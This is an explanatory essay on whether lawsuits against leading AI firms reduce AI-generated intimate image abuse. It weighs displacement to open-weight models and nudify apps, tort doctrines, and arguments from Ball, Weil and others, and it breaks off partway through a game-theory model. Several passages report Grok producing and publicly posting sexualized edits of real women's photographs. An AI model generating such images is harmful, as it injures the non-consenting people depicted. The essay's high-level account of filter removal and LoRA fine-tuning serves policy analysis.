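# Does suing leading AI firms still reduce image and video abuse once the technology is widely available?

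## How AI images and video are made and supplied, and what liability is for

Generative AI can produce a realistic picture or video from a written request, or alter a photograph that the user supplies. Until 2022 only a few companies had good systems. Anyone with a capable home computer can now run one, and sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown have surged since 2022. This material is usually called non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), or child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when it shows a child. Its victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. Some victims and prosecutors have taken legal action against the leading firms, such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, which train and sell access to the strongest models. These firms are easy to find and able to pay. People disagree about whether suing them still reduces the abuse, now that many other suppliers offer similar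 tools.

On January 2, 2026, a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on the social network X. By the next day Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, had produced and publicly posted a version that showed her in a revealing bikini. The image stayed up for three days and more than a hundred people saw it, according to her court complaint, which Hendrix describes in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (2026). She also alleges that X refused to take it down.

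Her photograph could have been altered in the same way without xAI. A stranger could have uploaded it to a nudify app, which turns ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The app's operator may be anonymous or abroad. Someone with a little technical skill could also have altered it at home, using a model downloaded for free. Her injury would be much the same in each case, but her chances of finding a defendant, and of collecting any money from one, would be very different.

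### From the developer to the posted image

Each of these tools is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (the weights, or parameters) that a developer has adjusted by training on a huge collection of images. Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. When a user types a request, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits the request. Many video generators work on the same principle.

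A developer's ability to prevent misuse depends mostly on where the model's weights end up. A closed model stays on the developer's own servers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, so every request goes through the developer's systems. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that the developer can therefore watch for suspicious requests, check a user's age or identity, train the model to refuse, and cut off a user or business customer who gets around the rules. Ramakrishnan considers these safeguards "decidedly imperfect" but still a substantial protection.

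An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. Anyone can change it and run it on their own machine. Ramakrishnan treats release as irreversible, because the developer can no longer monitor the model or correct flaws in the copies that people already hold. Some developers ship a filter with the model, but it runs on the user's computer and the user can switch it off, as Kamachee, Casper and colleagues point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how companies' release decisions shape misuse.

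An open-weight developer therefore has to do its prevention before release. It can leave sexual images out of the training data, so that anyone who wants such output has to teach it to the model first. Kamachee and colleagues consider this a real barrier, though a determined person can overcome it. The developer can also try to remove the ability after training. Most current methods for this are brittle, although one from 2025 withstood up to 2,500 steps of hostile retraining. Finally, it can test how the model behaves after someone has retrained it for abuse, since much of the misuse involves retrained models. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular families of open-weight video models and found no developer that reported running such a test. Some may have run one privately, so outsiders cannot tell how much the developers knew about the risk.

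This retraining is called fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the harmless example of a person who wants better pictures of livestock and trains a general image model on photographs of cows. The modified model is a derivative of the original. Fine-tuning an image model used to take a lot of computing power, which limited the number of derivatives. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduced the computing power needed by leaving the original weights frozen and training only a small add-on.

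Suppose one layer of a model is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. Ordinary fine-tuning may adjust all one million. LoRA instead trains two thin tables, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, and adds their product to the original weights, which stay frozen. Together the two tables hold 16,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as the original. The trained tables form a LoRA adapter, a small file that people can share separately and load on top of the base model. Hawkins and colleagues report that an adapter for depicting a particular person can take as few as 20 images and 15 minutes to make on a consumer-grade computer.

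So a hobbyist, not just a company, can make derivatives. Unlike the original developer, a hobbyist who makes an adapter of a real person knows whose likeness it reproduces.

Many derivatives reach the public through model hubs, websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai that host models for download. A hub's staff can see each file, its name and description, and its download count, but not what people make after downloading it. They can delete files, and both hubs' terms forbid non-consensual sexual content. Detection also relies on labels. Hawkins and colleagues identified adapters of real people from names, tags and descriptions, so an uploader who chose a bland name would be harder to catch. Kamachee and colleagues nevertheless call developers and hubs the critical bottlenecks of the chain, because there are few of them and many people downstream.

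People without technical skill mostly need an app that lets them use a model through a web page or phone. The operator of a nudify app receives the photograph and delivers the result, so it could stop every abusive image it produces, but doing so would end its business. The apps' suppliers are harder to identify. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, drew on more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind NCII and found that nudify services advertise their use of generative AI without specifying the model. They know of no study that has traced these services to particular models. A victim who identifies the app may still not know whose model it runs, or whether that model is open-weight or closed.

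The user picks the victim and is best placed to know that she has not agreed. The site where the image appears is the last party involved. Its moderators see the finished image, often with no sign of how it was made, and can only take it down. Since May 2026 the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law, has required public platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, but other people may have saved copies by then.

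*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same difficulty in AI supply chains generally, where developers understand the weaknesses of their models and users understand the uses, but nobody has a complete understanding of both. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that the lines between those who build, adapt and integrate general-purpose models are often blurry, which makes it harder to divide responsibility among them. Dividing responsibility was simpler in the South Carolina case because xAI and X belong to the same corporate group, which supplied the model, the chatbot and the site where the picture appeared, and could have stepped in at any of those points.

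### What liability is for

A victim who wants money or a court order from one of these parties will usually turn to tort law. This branch of private law lets the victim of a wrong seek a remedy from the person who injured her, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) explains. Although the remedy is for a past injury, the prospect of a damaging judgment or an expensive settlement can also push AI companies towards safer practices, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

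The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarises economists' rule for assigning liability as placing it on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent or reduce the harm most cheaply. In an invented example, a filter would cost a developer $2 million a year and prevent 10,000 abusive images, each of which does $1,000 worth of harm. Without liability, the developer saves $2 million by leaving the filter out, but if it must pay for the harm, it would owe $10 million and so installs the filter. If the sites where the images appear would have to spend $20 million on moderators to get the same result, it makes sense to hold the developer liable.

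People who accept this rule still disagree about who the cheapest avoider is. Cato's writers think that makers of AI tools are unlikely to be the cheapest avoiders of securities fraud and similar violations. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, an online essay, starts from the same rule but leans toward holding makers responsible, because some people will always deliberately misuse a product that everybody can get, and only its design can stop them. With NCII, the cheapest precaution is for the user not to alter the photograph. But users are numerous and hard to identify, and many are teenagers with little money, so attention shifts to someone further up the supply chain whom the threat of a lawsuit can influence.

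Four pieces of law largely determine whether it can.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk of injuring others. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites a common formula that treats conduct as negligent when P × L > B, but notes that scholars dispute it. P is the probability of harm, L is its size, and B is usually the burden of preventing it. By this formula, the developer in the example above would be negligent if it left out its filter. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, but adds that courts recognise a duty to avoid purely emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. That is a problem for victims of NCII, whose injuries are often emotional.

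To win a design defect claim, the victim has to show that the product's design was not reasonably safe, typically because a safer and feasible design existed, and that the flaw was a substantial factor in her injury. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* also describes weighing the product's usefulness against its dangers. Most of the United States has not settled whether an AI model counts as a product or as a service to which only negligence applies.

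A developer may avoid liability because a user committed the abuse. A wrongful act by somebody else can break the chain of causation, and is then called a superseding cause. US courts have also declined to make some sellers police their customers. Car dealers, for instance, need not check that a buyer holds a valid licence. However, Ramakrishnan cites a long-standing rule that a crime does not excuse a careless party when the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause but that the developer may still share liability for having built a tool so easy to exploit.

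Section 230, a 1996 US statute, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. EFF's *Section 230* (2025), a short guide from a digital rights group, summarizes the principle as "we are responsible for our own actions and statements". Baldocchi writes that this protection has usually left victims of deepfakes with only the individual offender to sue. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in a policy newsletter, stresses that the statute covers posts by third parties and does not mention software in general. A picture from a company's own model falls somewhere between a third-party post and software, since the user supplied the request and the photograph while the company's system generated the result.

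### Total abuse, and the victim's own claim

If a victim overcomes all these obstacles and wins, and the developer installs its filter, abuse on that developer's product falls. Deterrence, though, concerns the total amount of abuse, and whether that falls depends on what the blocked users do next.

The displacement rate, d, is the share of blocked misuse that reappears at another supplier. Blocking 10,000 images therefore lowers the total by 10,000 × (1 − d). At a rate of 50%, the filter in the example prevents 5,000 images and $5 million of harm, well above its $2 million cost. At 80% it only breaks even. At 95% it prevents 500 images, and the developer is no longer the cheapest avoider of much of the harm, even though its own record looks excellent because it still blocks all 10,000. A count of images is a crude measure, since a picture that appears publicly under the victim's own post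 may do more damage than one that stays on a stranger's hard drive.

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that safeguards at one company are futile because others will supply the same thing. Ding and colleagues are more cautious and list the ripple effects of shutting down one part of the system among the questions researchers still need to study.

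Compensation does not depend on the displacement rate. The woman in South Carolina suffered panic and fear for her job, according to her complaint, because of a picture that came from Grok. Even if the person behind it would otherwise have used a nudify app, that would not repair her injury, and a court could order payment even if the total amount of abuse did not change. The TAKE IT DOWN Act provides for prosecution and removal but not damages, so a victim who wants money has to seek it under other law, from a defendant who can pay. A small operator who cannot be found or has no assets is judgment-proof, meaning she may win and collect nothing.

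There are also ways to compensate her without a lawsuit. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report on harms from AI agents, discusses no-fault schemes, which pay injured people quickly without deciding who was to blame.

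## The case that suing leading firms changes little

A court can compensate the woman in South Carolina whatever other abusers do next, but sceptics doubt that a judgment against xAI would reduce the number of women in her position. They argue that suing a leading firm sends people who want such images to other suppliers, which keep no logs, report nothing to the police and have no assets worth suing for. They add that the sued firm's lawful customers get a more cautious product. No single writer makes the whole argument. Its parts come from people who were mostly addressing other questions, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

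### Where a refused user goes

In Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026), an interview from the month of the Grok scandal, an expert predicted that people would still be able to make such images even if Grok came to behave like the other major models, adding, "It just won't be as easy." Sceptics stress that people could still make the images, while defenders of liability stress the added difficulty.

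Many of the other suppliers have no ties to a leading firm. *Policy or Community?* (2026), a study of people who publish derivatives on model hubs, describes them as individuals who have no formal affiliation with, or contractual obligations to, technology companies, and who expect others to adopt and adapt what they make. A judgment against xAI or OpenAI does not bind them, and neither firm has a contract with them to cancel.

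The effect of suing a leading firm depends partly on how much abuse its models add to what would happen anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls this kind of added harm marginal risk and examines it for open-weight models. It credits a 2023 study of services for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) with showing that open models were driving growth in the use of these services. But the study did not compare open models with closed ones, or with older tools such as Photoshop. Sceptics of the lawsuits can ask how much abuse closed models add, but they lack the same comparison.

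*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives the fullest account of switching. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to AI models without offering a supervised alternative "may displace risks rather than reduce them". Demand moves from services that are at least partly auditable to informal channels, foreign providers and models running on private computers. Total demand may fall a little, but the authorities see much less of what remains. Gomes compares model weights with strong encryption, which the US government failed to contain in the 1990s because anybody could copy the code.

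Gomes's evidence for displacement comes from other settings. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips, smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of them in about seven months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employers had banned. Both cases involve people with a strong and continuing need for the product, so they are weaker evidence about a teenager who alters a classmate's photograph because a tool is easily available. Gomes is also writing about restrictions on open-weight models, whereas a lawsuit against a closed firm does not restrict those models and may only add a filter to a service that lawful customers keep using. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, but claims that the gain depends on what else is available.

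A model on a home computer sends no reports to the authorities, so they lose a source of information when an abuser leaves a large firm. A July 2026 lawsuit by xAI against one of its own users gives some idea of that loss. In the part of the complaint reproduced in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, xAI states that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for suspected CSAM, and that at least 244 arrests followed. The figures do not separate images made with Grok from other material.

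But logs help only if the firm hands them over. One victim suing xAI alleges that the company reported only the original photograph of her, and did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the address information that would have identified the offender. She also alleges that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other AI models. If so, some abusers do look for less restrictive tools, as the sceptics say, but this one chose a leading firm's product even though he could have downloaded a free model.

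### Why the next supplier has little to fear

A user refused by a leading firm's model may turn to a small nudify app. The app's operator is arguably more to blame than any leading firm, but the threat of damages may hardly affect an operator with few assets. Shavell (1986) explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to be careful than if the harm had been $30,000.

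Suppose an operator can spend $5,000 on a safety check that lowers the chance of causing $100,000 of harm from 10% to 4%. The check prevents $6,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, where the operator pays for any harm regardless of care, a rich operator saves that $6,000 and buys the check. An operator with $60,000 in assets can't pay more than that, so it saves only 6% of $60,000, or $3,600, and skips the check.

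Negligence does somewhat better than strict liability. A careful operator owes nothing under negligence, so buying the check removes the entire 10% risk of losing $60,000. That expected loss of $6,000 is more than the price of the check, so the operator buys it. With only $30,000 to lose, the expected loss is $3,000, and the operator skips the check under either rule. Shavell's general result is that negligence keeps people careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, but below some level neither rule works.

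A nudify app causes harm by doing what it was built to do, so whether to run one at all matters more than how carefully to run it. In Shavell's analysis, people with few assets also take up risky activities too often, because they do not pay for all the harm they cause.

Victims may also never find the operator. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate this problem from insolvency because economists had often used one name for both. In the example, if victims can identify the operator only one time in ten, the $3,000 risk falls to $300. Compulsory insurance, one of the remedies Shavell discusses, would do little about an operator whom nobody can identify.

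Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to a party that has assets and can control the person causing the harm. The developer of a closed model fits this description when a nudify app uses the model through its programming interface, because the developer is solvent and can cut the app off. The sceptical case is therefore stronger for apps that run on downloaded open-weight models, because suing a closed-model developer gives nobody any control over them.

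### When a lawsuit could make things worse

The displacement rate, d, only counts images. It treats an image made elsewhere as exactly as harmful as one made at the sued firm, which the sceptics deny. Let R be the number of abusive images that the sued firm stops, and h the harm of a displaced image relative to an original one. Of the R images stopped, d × R reappear elsewhere, each doing h times the harm. So:

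harm avoided = R − R·d·h = R(1 − d·h)

The result is in units of one original image's harm. With invented values of R = 1,000,000 and h = 1.5, a displacement rate of 0.3 gives 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.45), or 550,000 images' worth of harm avoided. At a rate of 0.8 the product d·h is 1.2, and total harm rises by the equivalent of 200,000 images, even though fewer images exist than before. The break-even point is d = 1/h, which here is about 0.67. Other invented values, again with R at one million, give:

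| Relative harm of a displaced image (h) | d = 0.3 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 850,000 | 750,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 | 700,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| 1.5 | 550,000 | 250,000 | −200,000 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 0 | −600,000 |

Much therefore depends on h, which nobody has estimated well. It could exceed 1 because an open-weight model without a filter may produce more explicit images, because no one reports the offender, or because the people who bother to switch are the most determined. It could also be well below 1, because Grok posted its pictures publicly and some images made at home stay private. If h is below 1, the lawsuit cannot increase total harm, because d is a share and cannot exceed 1. Anyone who claims that lawsuits backfire therefore has to show both that many abusers switch and that displaced images do more damage than the ones they replace.

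The weaker claim that lawsuits do more harm than good is easier to support, because the formula leaves out lawful users, who may lose features or have innocent requests refused. Suppose the sued firm handles a billion lawful requests a year, and its new filter blocks a million abusive images but wrongly refuses 0.5% of the lawful requests. That makes five million mistaken refusals. Being refused a holiday picture is a small annoyance next to a sexual image of a real person, but if most of the blocked abuse reappears elsewhere, the refusals may together outweigh the remaining benefit.

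### Ball's argument against the courts

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) objects to tort liability because of how lawsuits over users' misconduct would affect AI development. Ball, a policy researcher who also writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, does not rely on displacement in his argument.

He compares AI with electricity, railways and the telephone. A person who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, but a power company may have to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire. He argues that lawmakers regulate these industries heavily but largely spare them from paying for customers' misconduct because their services have so many possible uses. Making providers pay for all of that misconduct would be like charging them for "the negative externalities of civilization itself".

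Ball thinks intelligence is an even harder case, because liability usually depends on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Intelligence lies behind every human action, so almost any misuse of it is foreseeable in some sense. He imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence. If its owner were liable for everything the drinkers later did, nobody would sell the water.

Ball also objects on practical grounds that victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and the US company Anthropic. If a firm deployed Manus and hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part. Judges and juries without expertise would then write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in US tort cases reaches victims, compared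 with an estimated 85% under the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

These arguments are stronger for a general-purpose model than for a feature that edits photographs of people. A developer can foresee that some users will try to make fake nude images of their classmates without foreseeing everything that AI can do. The telephone comparison is also weaker when the provider's own system generates the image and, in Grok's case, posts it. Ball's point about deep pockets is stronger when a small app uses a large firm's model, but the large firm may then also be the only party able to cut off the app's access.

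Ball describes an AI system that could commit 10,000 frauds a day, and calls it unjust to leave all the resulting work to the police and taxpayers. He proposes private governance instead. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards, and developers could choose to join one and submit to yearly audits. In return, certified developers would receive a safe harbour, meaning protection from tort claims over harm caused by users' misuse, except where the developer's conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

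Developers might all choose the most lenient certifying body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would lose its protection. Lawmakers could also limit the safe harbour, for instance to incidents causing less than $500 million in property damage, but no single NCII victim's losses would come near that ceiling.

Ball designed the standards around physical injury and loss of property, but the safe harbour would cover all tort claims over misuse. A victim of NCII, whose injury is mostly emotional, could therefore lose her tort claim against a certified developer even though the audits need not test for the kind of harm she suffered. Statutory claims would survive, as presumably would a claim that the company itself had published the image.

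### What sceptics would do instead

Most people who make this case would hold users responsible first. According to Deepfake Watch, Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, argued in January 2026 that Grok acts only on users' prompts, and that anyone who makes illegal content with it should face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. xAI applied this argument in a July lawsuit that asks the court to make a user cover the cost of claims his victims bring against the company. Techdirt's writer has long held that users should be liable instead of platforms, but objects that xAI's complaint leaves out the company's own part in building and promoting the tool.

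The Trump administration takes a similar view of developers. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress bar states from penalizing AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". It would keep the TAKE IT DOWN Act and let states enforce general laws against CSAM, including AI-generated material. In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, Tran (2026) considers it unclear whether a state that requires a filter is regulating the developer's own design or punishing it for what users do. The recommendations are not law, and their prospects have worsened. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing bills on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

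Gomes would hold commercial distributors of open-weight models and companies that sell fine-tuning liable for foreseeable harm, but concedes that liability does little about people who are not in business. Gomes would rely more on safeguards built into AI chips, which could check how models run even after anyone can download them. Replacing the chips already in use would take years, and governments could also use the new ones for surveillance.

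*Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) considers the same targets and concludes that the makers of the AI tools should pay, because users are hard to identify and typically judgment-proof, while Section 230 shields the platforms. Shavell's problem therefore also counts against the sceptics, since the defendants they prefer are as unable to pay damages as the suppliers they warn about. Criminal law is a partial answer, because the threat of prison works on people with no money. But prosecutors must first identify the offender, and for that they often need records from a company that keeps them.

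### What would have to be true

The sceptical case depends on a high displacement rate, meaning that much of the blocked abuse reappears elsewhere. If displaced images do 1.5 times the harm of those they replace, more than two-thirds of the blocked abuse must reappear before a lawsuit makes matters worse. A lower rate would be enough if the lawsuit also heavily burdens lawful users. Whether abusers switch that often is an empirical question.

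The argument also depends on lawsuits having little effect on future models. The formula treats the other suppliers as fixed, but a judgment could change what leading firms build next and what smaller developers copy from them. Ball himself expects the practices of leading firms to become a benchmark for the industry. He also expects a costly capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. That favours the sceptics, because a precaution at the leading firm would then matter only until others catch up.

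The filter's net effect depends on how long good substitutes take to arrive. Suppose, with the invented numbers above, that a leading firm's new video model has none for two years. If d is 0.3 during those years, the filter avoids 550,000 images' worth of harm a year, or 1.1 million in all. If d then jumps to 0.8, the filter adds 200,000 images' worth of harm a year, which would take five and a half years to cancel the earlier gain. If substitutes arrive after two months instead, the gain is only about 92,000, and the added harm cancels it in less than six months.

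## The case that liability still matters

The sceptics' conclusion depends on how many refused users go elsewhere, so defenders of liability start by asking who those users are. A determined abuser with a good home computer will find another model, but a fifteen-year-old acting on impulse, with a chatbot already open on a phone, may not bother. If most abuse comes from people like the teenager, the displacement rate is low, and most of the abuse that a few large firms block under legal pressure will not happen elsewhere.

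### Small obstacles

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a safeguard can reduce harm without stopping everybody. They are answering the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument about open-weight video models and the hubs that host them, but people who sue closed firms face the same objection. Many offenders are minors with little skill, and every extra step deters some of them. Kamachee and colleagues compare this to online piracy, which fell when search engines made illegal copies harder to find.

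Supporters of liability also expect safeguards to stop models from producing sexual content that nobody requested. They expect safeguards to keep abusive tools out of mainstream use, so that fewer people come to see them as normal, and to let the law single out users who deliberately get around a filter.

Most of this argument is reasoning. The paper relies on an article about deepfake bullying in schools for the age of offenders, and gives no figure for the teenagers' share. A 2026 count that Ding and colleagues cite found nearly 90 schools and 600 students affected worldwide. That confirms a serious problem among teenagers, but it doesn't establish how much of all NCII they make.

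The obstacle may also be very low. Ding and colleagues describe an audit in which common search terms for nudify apps all returned at least one such app in the first 20 results on Google, Yahoo and Bing. A teenager refused by a leading firm's chatbot may need only one search and a small payment to get a substitute. So the friction argument is weak if only the leading firms add friction.

### Turning a rare act into a common one

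A better reason to expect little displacement is that a widely distributed tool reaches many people who would not look for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a social network has 100 million users and that one in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 people, would look for a separate app to undress somebody in a photograph. If the network puts an image editor beside every photograph, perhaps one user in 500, or 200,000 people, tries it for this purpose. When the network removes the editor, at most 10,000 of them carry on elsewhere, a displacement rate of at most 5%. The rate would be far higher for the closure of an obscure app whose users had all gone looking for it.

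Grok's history fits this pattern. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in public on X. In November Kamachee and colleagues sampled discussions of AI video tools on Reddit and found Grok's video generator less associated with explicit content than the main open-weight models. In late December users began widely misusing Grok's image editor to undress women, and one researcher counted 7,751 sexualized images in one hour on January 8, 2026. Free models had been able to make comparable images for more than three years, but none was built into the replies of a large social network.

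Nobody measured what happened at other suppliers in the same weeks, so some of those users may have come from nudify apps. Still, it is hard to believe that thousands of people an hour had already been doing the same thing elsewhere and just switched tools.

### Early releases and industry norms

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that the first widely available tools shape later ones by setting users' expectations and developers' priorities. Their example is LAION, an organization that published a huge training set of web images in March 2022. Researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had used the original to train image models that remain popular.

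Stability AI released its first open-weight image models in 2022 after training them on poorly filtered web data. It filtered out adult images before training the second generation, released that November, but appears to have dropped the filtering for the third, released in 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched a large model hub for explicit images made with each generation. They found at least 179,345 results for the first, 128 for the second and at least 300,000 for the third. Changes in the models' design may explain part of the gap, and the search counted all explicit images, most of which may depict no real person.

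In these counts, filtering almost eliminated explicit use of the filtered model, which is what a plaintiff could hope to achieve with a court order against one firm. But users complained on forums that the second generation was useless for such images, and they could keep using the first. As far as anyone can tell from the counts, displacement was high.

The episode also supports the case for liability, because customers punished Stability AI for filtering when the company faced little legal pressure to keep the filter. The prospect of damages would have given it a reason to resist the complaints.

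It is less clear that good conduct at a leading firm spreads by itself. In April 2022 OpenAI released an image model that ran on its own servers, and it filtered the training data, requests and results. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII of individuals at scale. Four months later Stability AI published its first-generation image model with a filter that users could switch off. OpenAI's example did not bind Stability AI, and a lawsuit against OpenAI would not have done so either.

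### Weil's argument for damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains why the threat of damages might work where setting an example fails. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he treats the risks of AI as a negative externality, a cost that an activity imposes on other people. The developer keeps the revenue while others bear part of the risk. Liability gives the developer a reason to keep looking for better precautions, whereas a regulator's rule gives it no reason to do more than the rule requires. Weil adds that companies respond to the liability they expect, so legislatures should settle the rules before the first cases reach judgment.

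The argument for liability is strongest for people harmed by a product they don't use. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that users harmed by a product can switch to a competitor, but an injured third party was never a customer and can't respond that way. Many victims of NCII are in this position because they have never used the tool that produced the image.

That is also Weil's main objection to safe harbours like the one Ball proposes. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a 2025 podcast interview, he criticized a California bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. The bill would have taken away the right to sue even from bystanders, who, unlike customers, cannot choose which certifier to trust. LawAI, a legal research institute, also argues in published comments that safe harbours are risky while nobody knows how large the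 dangers are or which precautions work.

Weil would often apply strict liability instead of negligence. He notes that when a driver in a heavy car hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to check whether AI firms used well-established safeguards, without asking whether they should have offered the product at all. Under strict liability, a firm would pay for the harm even if it had used those safeguards, so it would have to consider for itself whether to offer the product.

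He is much more cautious about deliberate misuse, however. In the interview he favoured strict liability for misuse only where a tool's risks to outsiders exceed the benefits that its developer cannot capture, and negligence in other cases. The state bills he helped draft create no new liability for misuse. Under his test, a general-purpose image editor would probably face only negligence claims, while a feature built to sexualize photographs of real people would probably face strict liability. His boldest proposals therefore offer little to most victims of NCII.

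Another of Weil's ideas applies better to image and video abuse. He wants punitive damages, meaning awards above the victim's actual loss, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, because ordinary compensation would deter too little. Ordinary compensation also deters too little when few victims sue. The invented filter described earlier costs $2 million a year and prevents $10 million of harm. If only one victim in ten wins compensation, the firm expects to pay $1 million and leaves the filter out. If awards were ten times the loss, it would expect to pay $10 million and would install the filter. Weil concedes that courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike large multiples.

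Weil's way of choosing a defendant poses a problem for suits against leading firms. He would look along the supply chain for the step that made the world riskier, and he gives less weight to a step that anyone could replace with something off the shelf. As free image models catch up, a leading firm's model becomes replaceable in this way. The claim against xAI would hold up better than most, because xAI's distinctive contribution was to put the image editor in a social network's replies and post the results. Weil also accepts that tort law alone cannot stop developers from moving to places with weaker rules or make foreign courts enforce a US judgment.

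### Suppliers of parts

If the risk comes from several steps, suing only the largest company leaves the others untouched. Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, addresses this as AI's "problem of many hands" in research that Mozilla (2025) commissioned. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI liability along value chain* (2025) quotes her explanation that an accident often has several causes, which the opacity of AI systems makes hard to separate.

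Botero Arcila's *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the law on suppliers of components and raw materials. Under the usual American rule, a company that sells a part is not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous machine, unless the part itself was defective or the company was substantially involved in the design work that made the machine dangerous. A maker of electric switches need not study every appliance that contains one, but it can be liable for a heater that catches fire if it had a substantial role in the faulty design.

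She argues from these cases that courts should consider each party's expertise and the stage at which a precaution would be most efficient. She would also have them ask where the system was used, what uses the supplier should have foreseen, and how far the supplier took part in the outcome.

With nudify apps, the image model is the component and the app is the finished product. A developer that sells general access to its model, with no sign of what a customer is building, resembles the maker of switches. It is more exposed to liability if it helps adapt the model or keeps serving a customer whose purpose has become obvious. An open-weight developer that trained on sexual images might face the claim that the component itself was defective. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving the model away would not by itself be an excuse.

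The analogy is imperfect. Component law mostly concerns products that malfunction, whereas a nudify app does what its operator intends. Someone injured by an appliance can usually take it apart and find out who made the switch, but victims of NCII often cannot learn which model an app runs. The doctrine also protects suppliers who could not have foreseen the use, so it may excuse the companies that can afford to pay. But foreseeability can also count against those companies, now that journalists and courts have described this misuse for years.

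### Mapping the whole system

Ding and colleagues would widen the range of possible targets further. They compare current efforts to a game of whack-a-mole, in which an image, model or app disappears and another quickly replaces it. To get out of the game, they sort the technologies behind NCII into 11 categories with five roles:

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, and the apps and chatbots that give access to them |
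| Distribution | Social networks, messaging services and other channels |
| Discovery | Communities that share techniques, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores |
| Infrastructure | Code and model hosts, and services such as cloud hosting and sign-in |
| Payment | Card companies and other payment processors |

Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on AI-generated intimate images and found that only five explicitly target technology companies. The great majority target the people who make, request or share the images.

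In the Grok scandal, news reports used "Grok" for a model, a chatbot and, in effect, the feed on X where the chatbot posted. On January 9, 2026, X limited the chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and mobile app. The abuse could therefore move to another of the company's products. A judgment covering the whole company would close all of these routes at once.

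The map shows which technologies are connected but does not estimate how much abuse passes through each connection, so a court or legislature cannot use it to determine where pressure would do the most good.

### How a weak rule can backfire

A mathematical model gives one reason for the law to cover both developers and app makers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game between a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and an app maker (the paper's "specialist"), which adapts it into a product. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split the revenue. The developer brings the model to safety level s₀, and the app maker raises it to s₁. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

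In the simplest version, revenue equals s₁ and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With an equal split, their profits are:

developer: ½s₁ − s₀²

app maker: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

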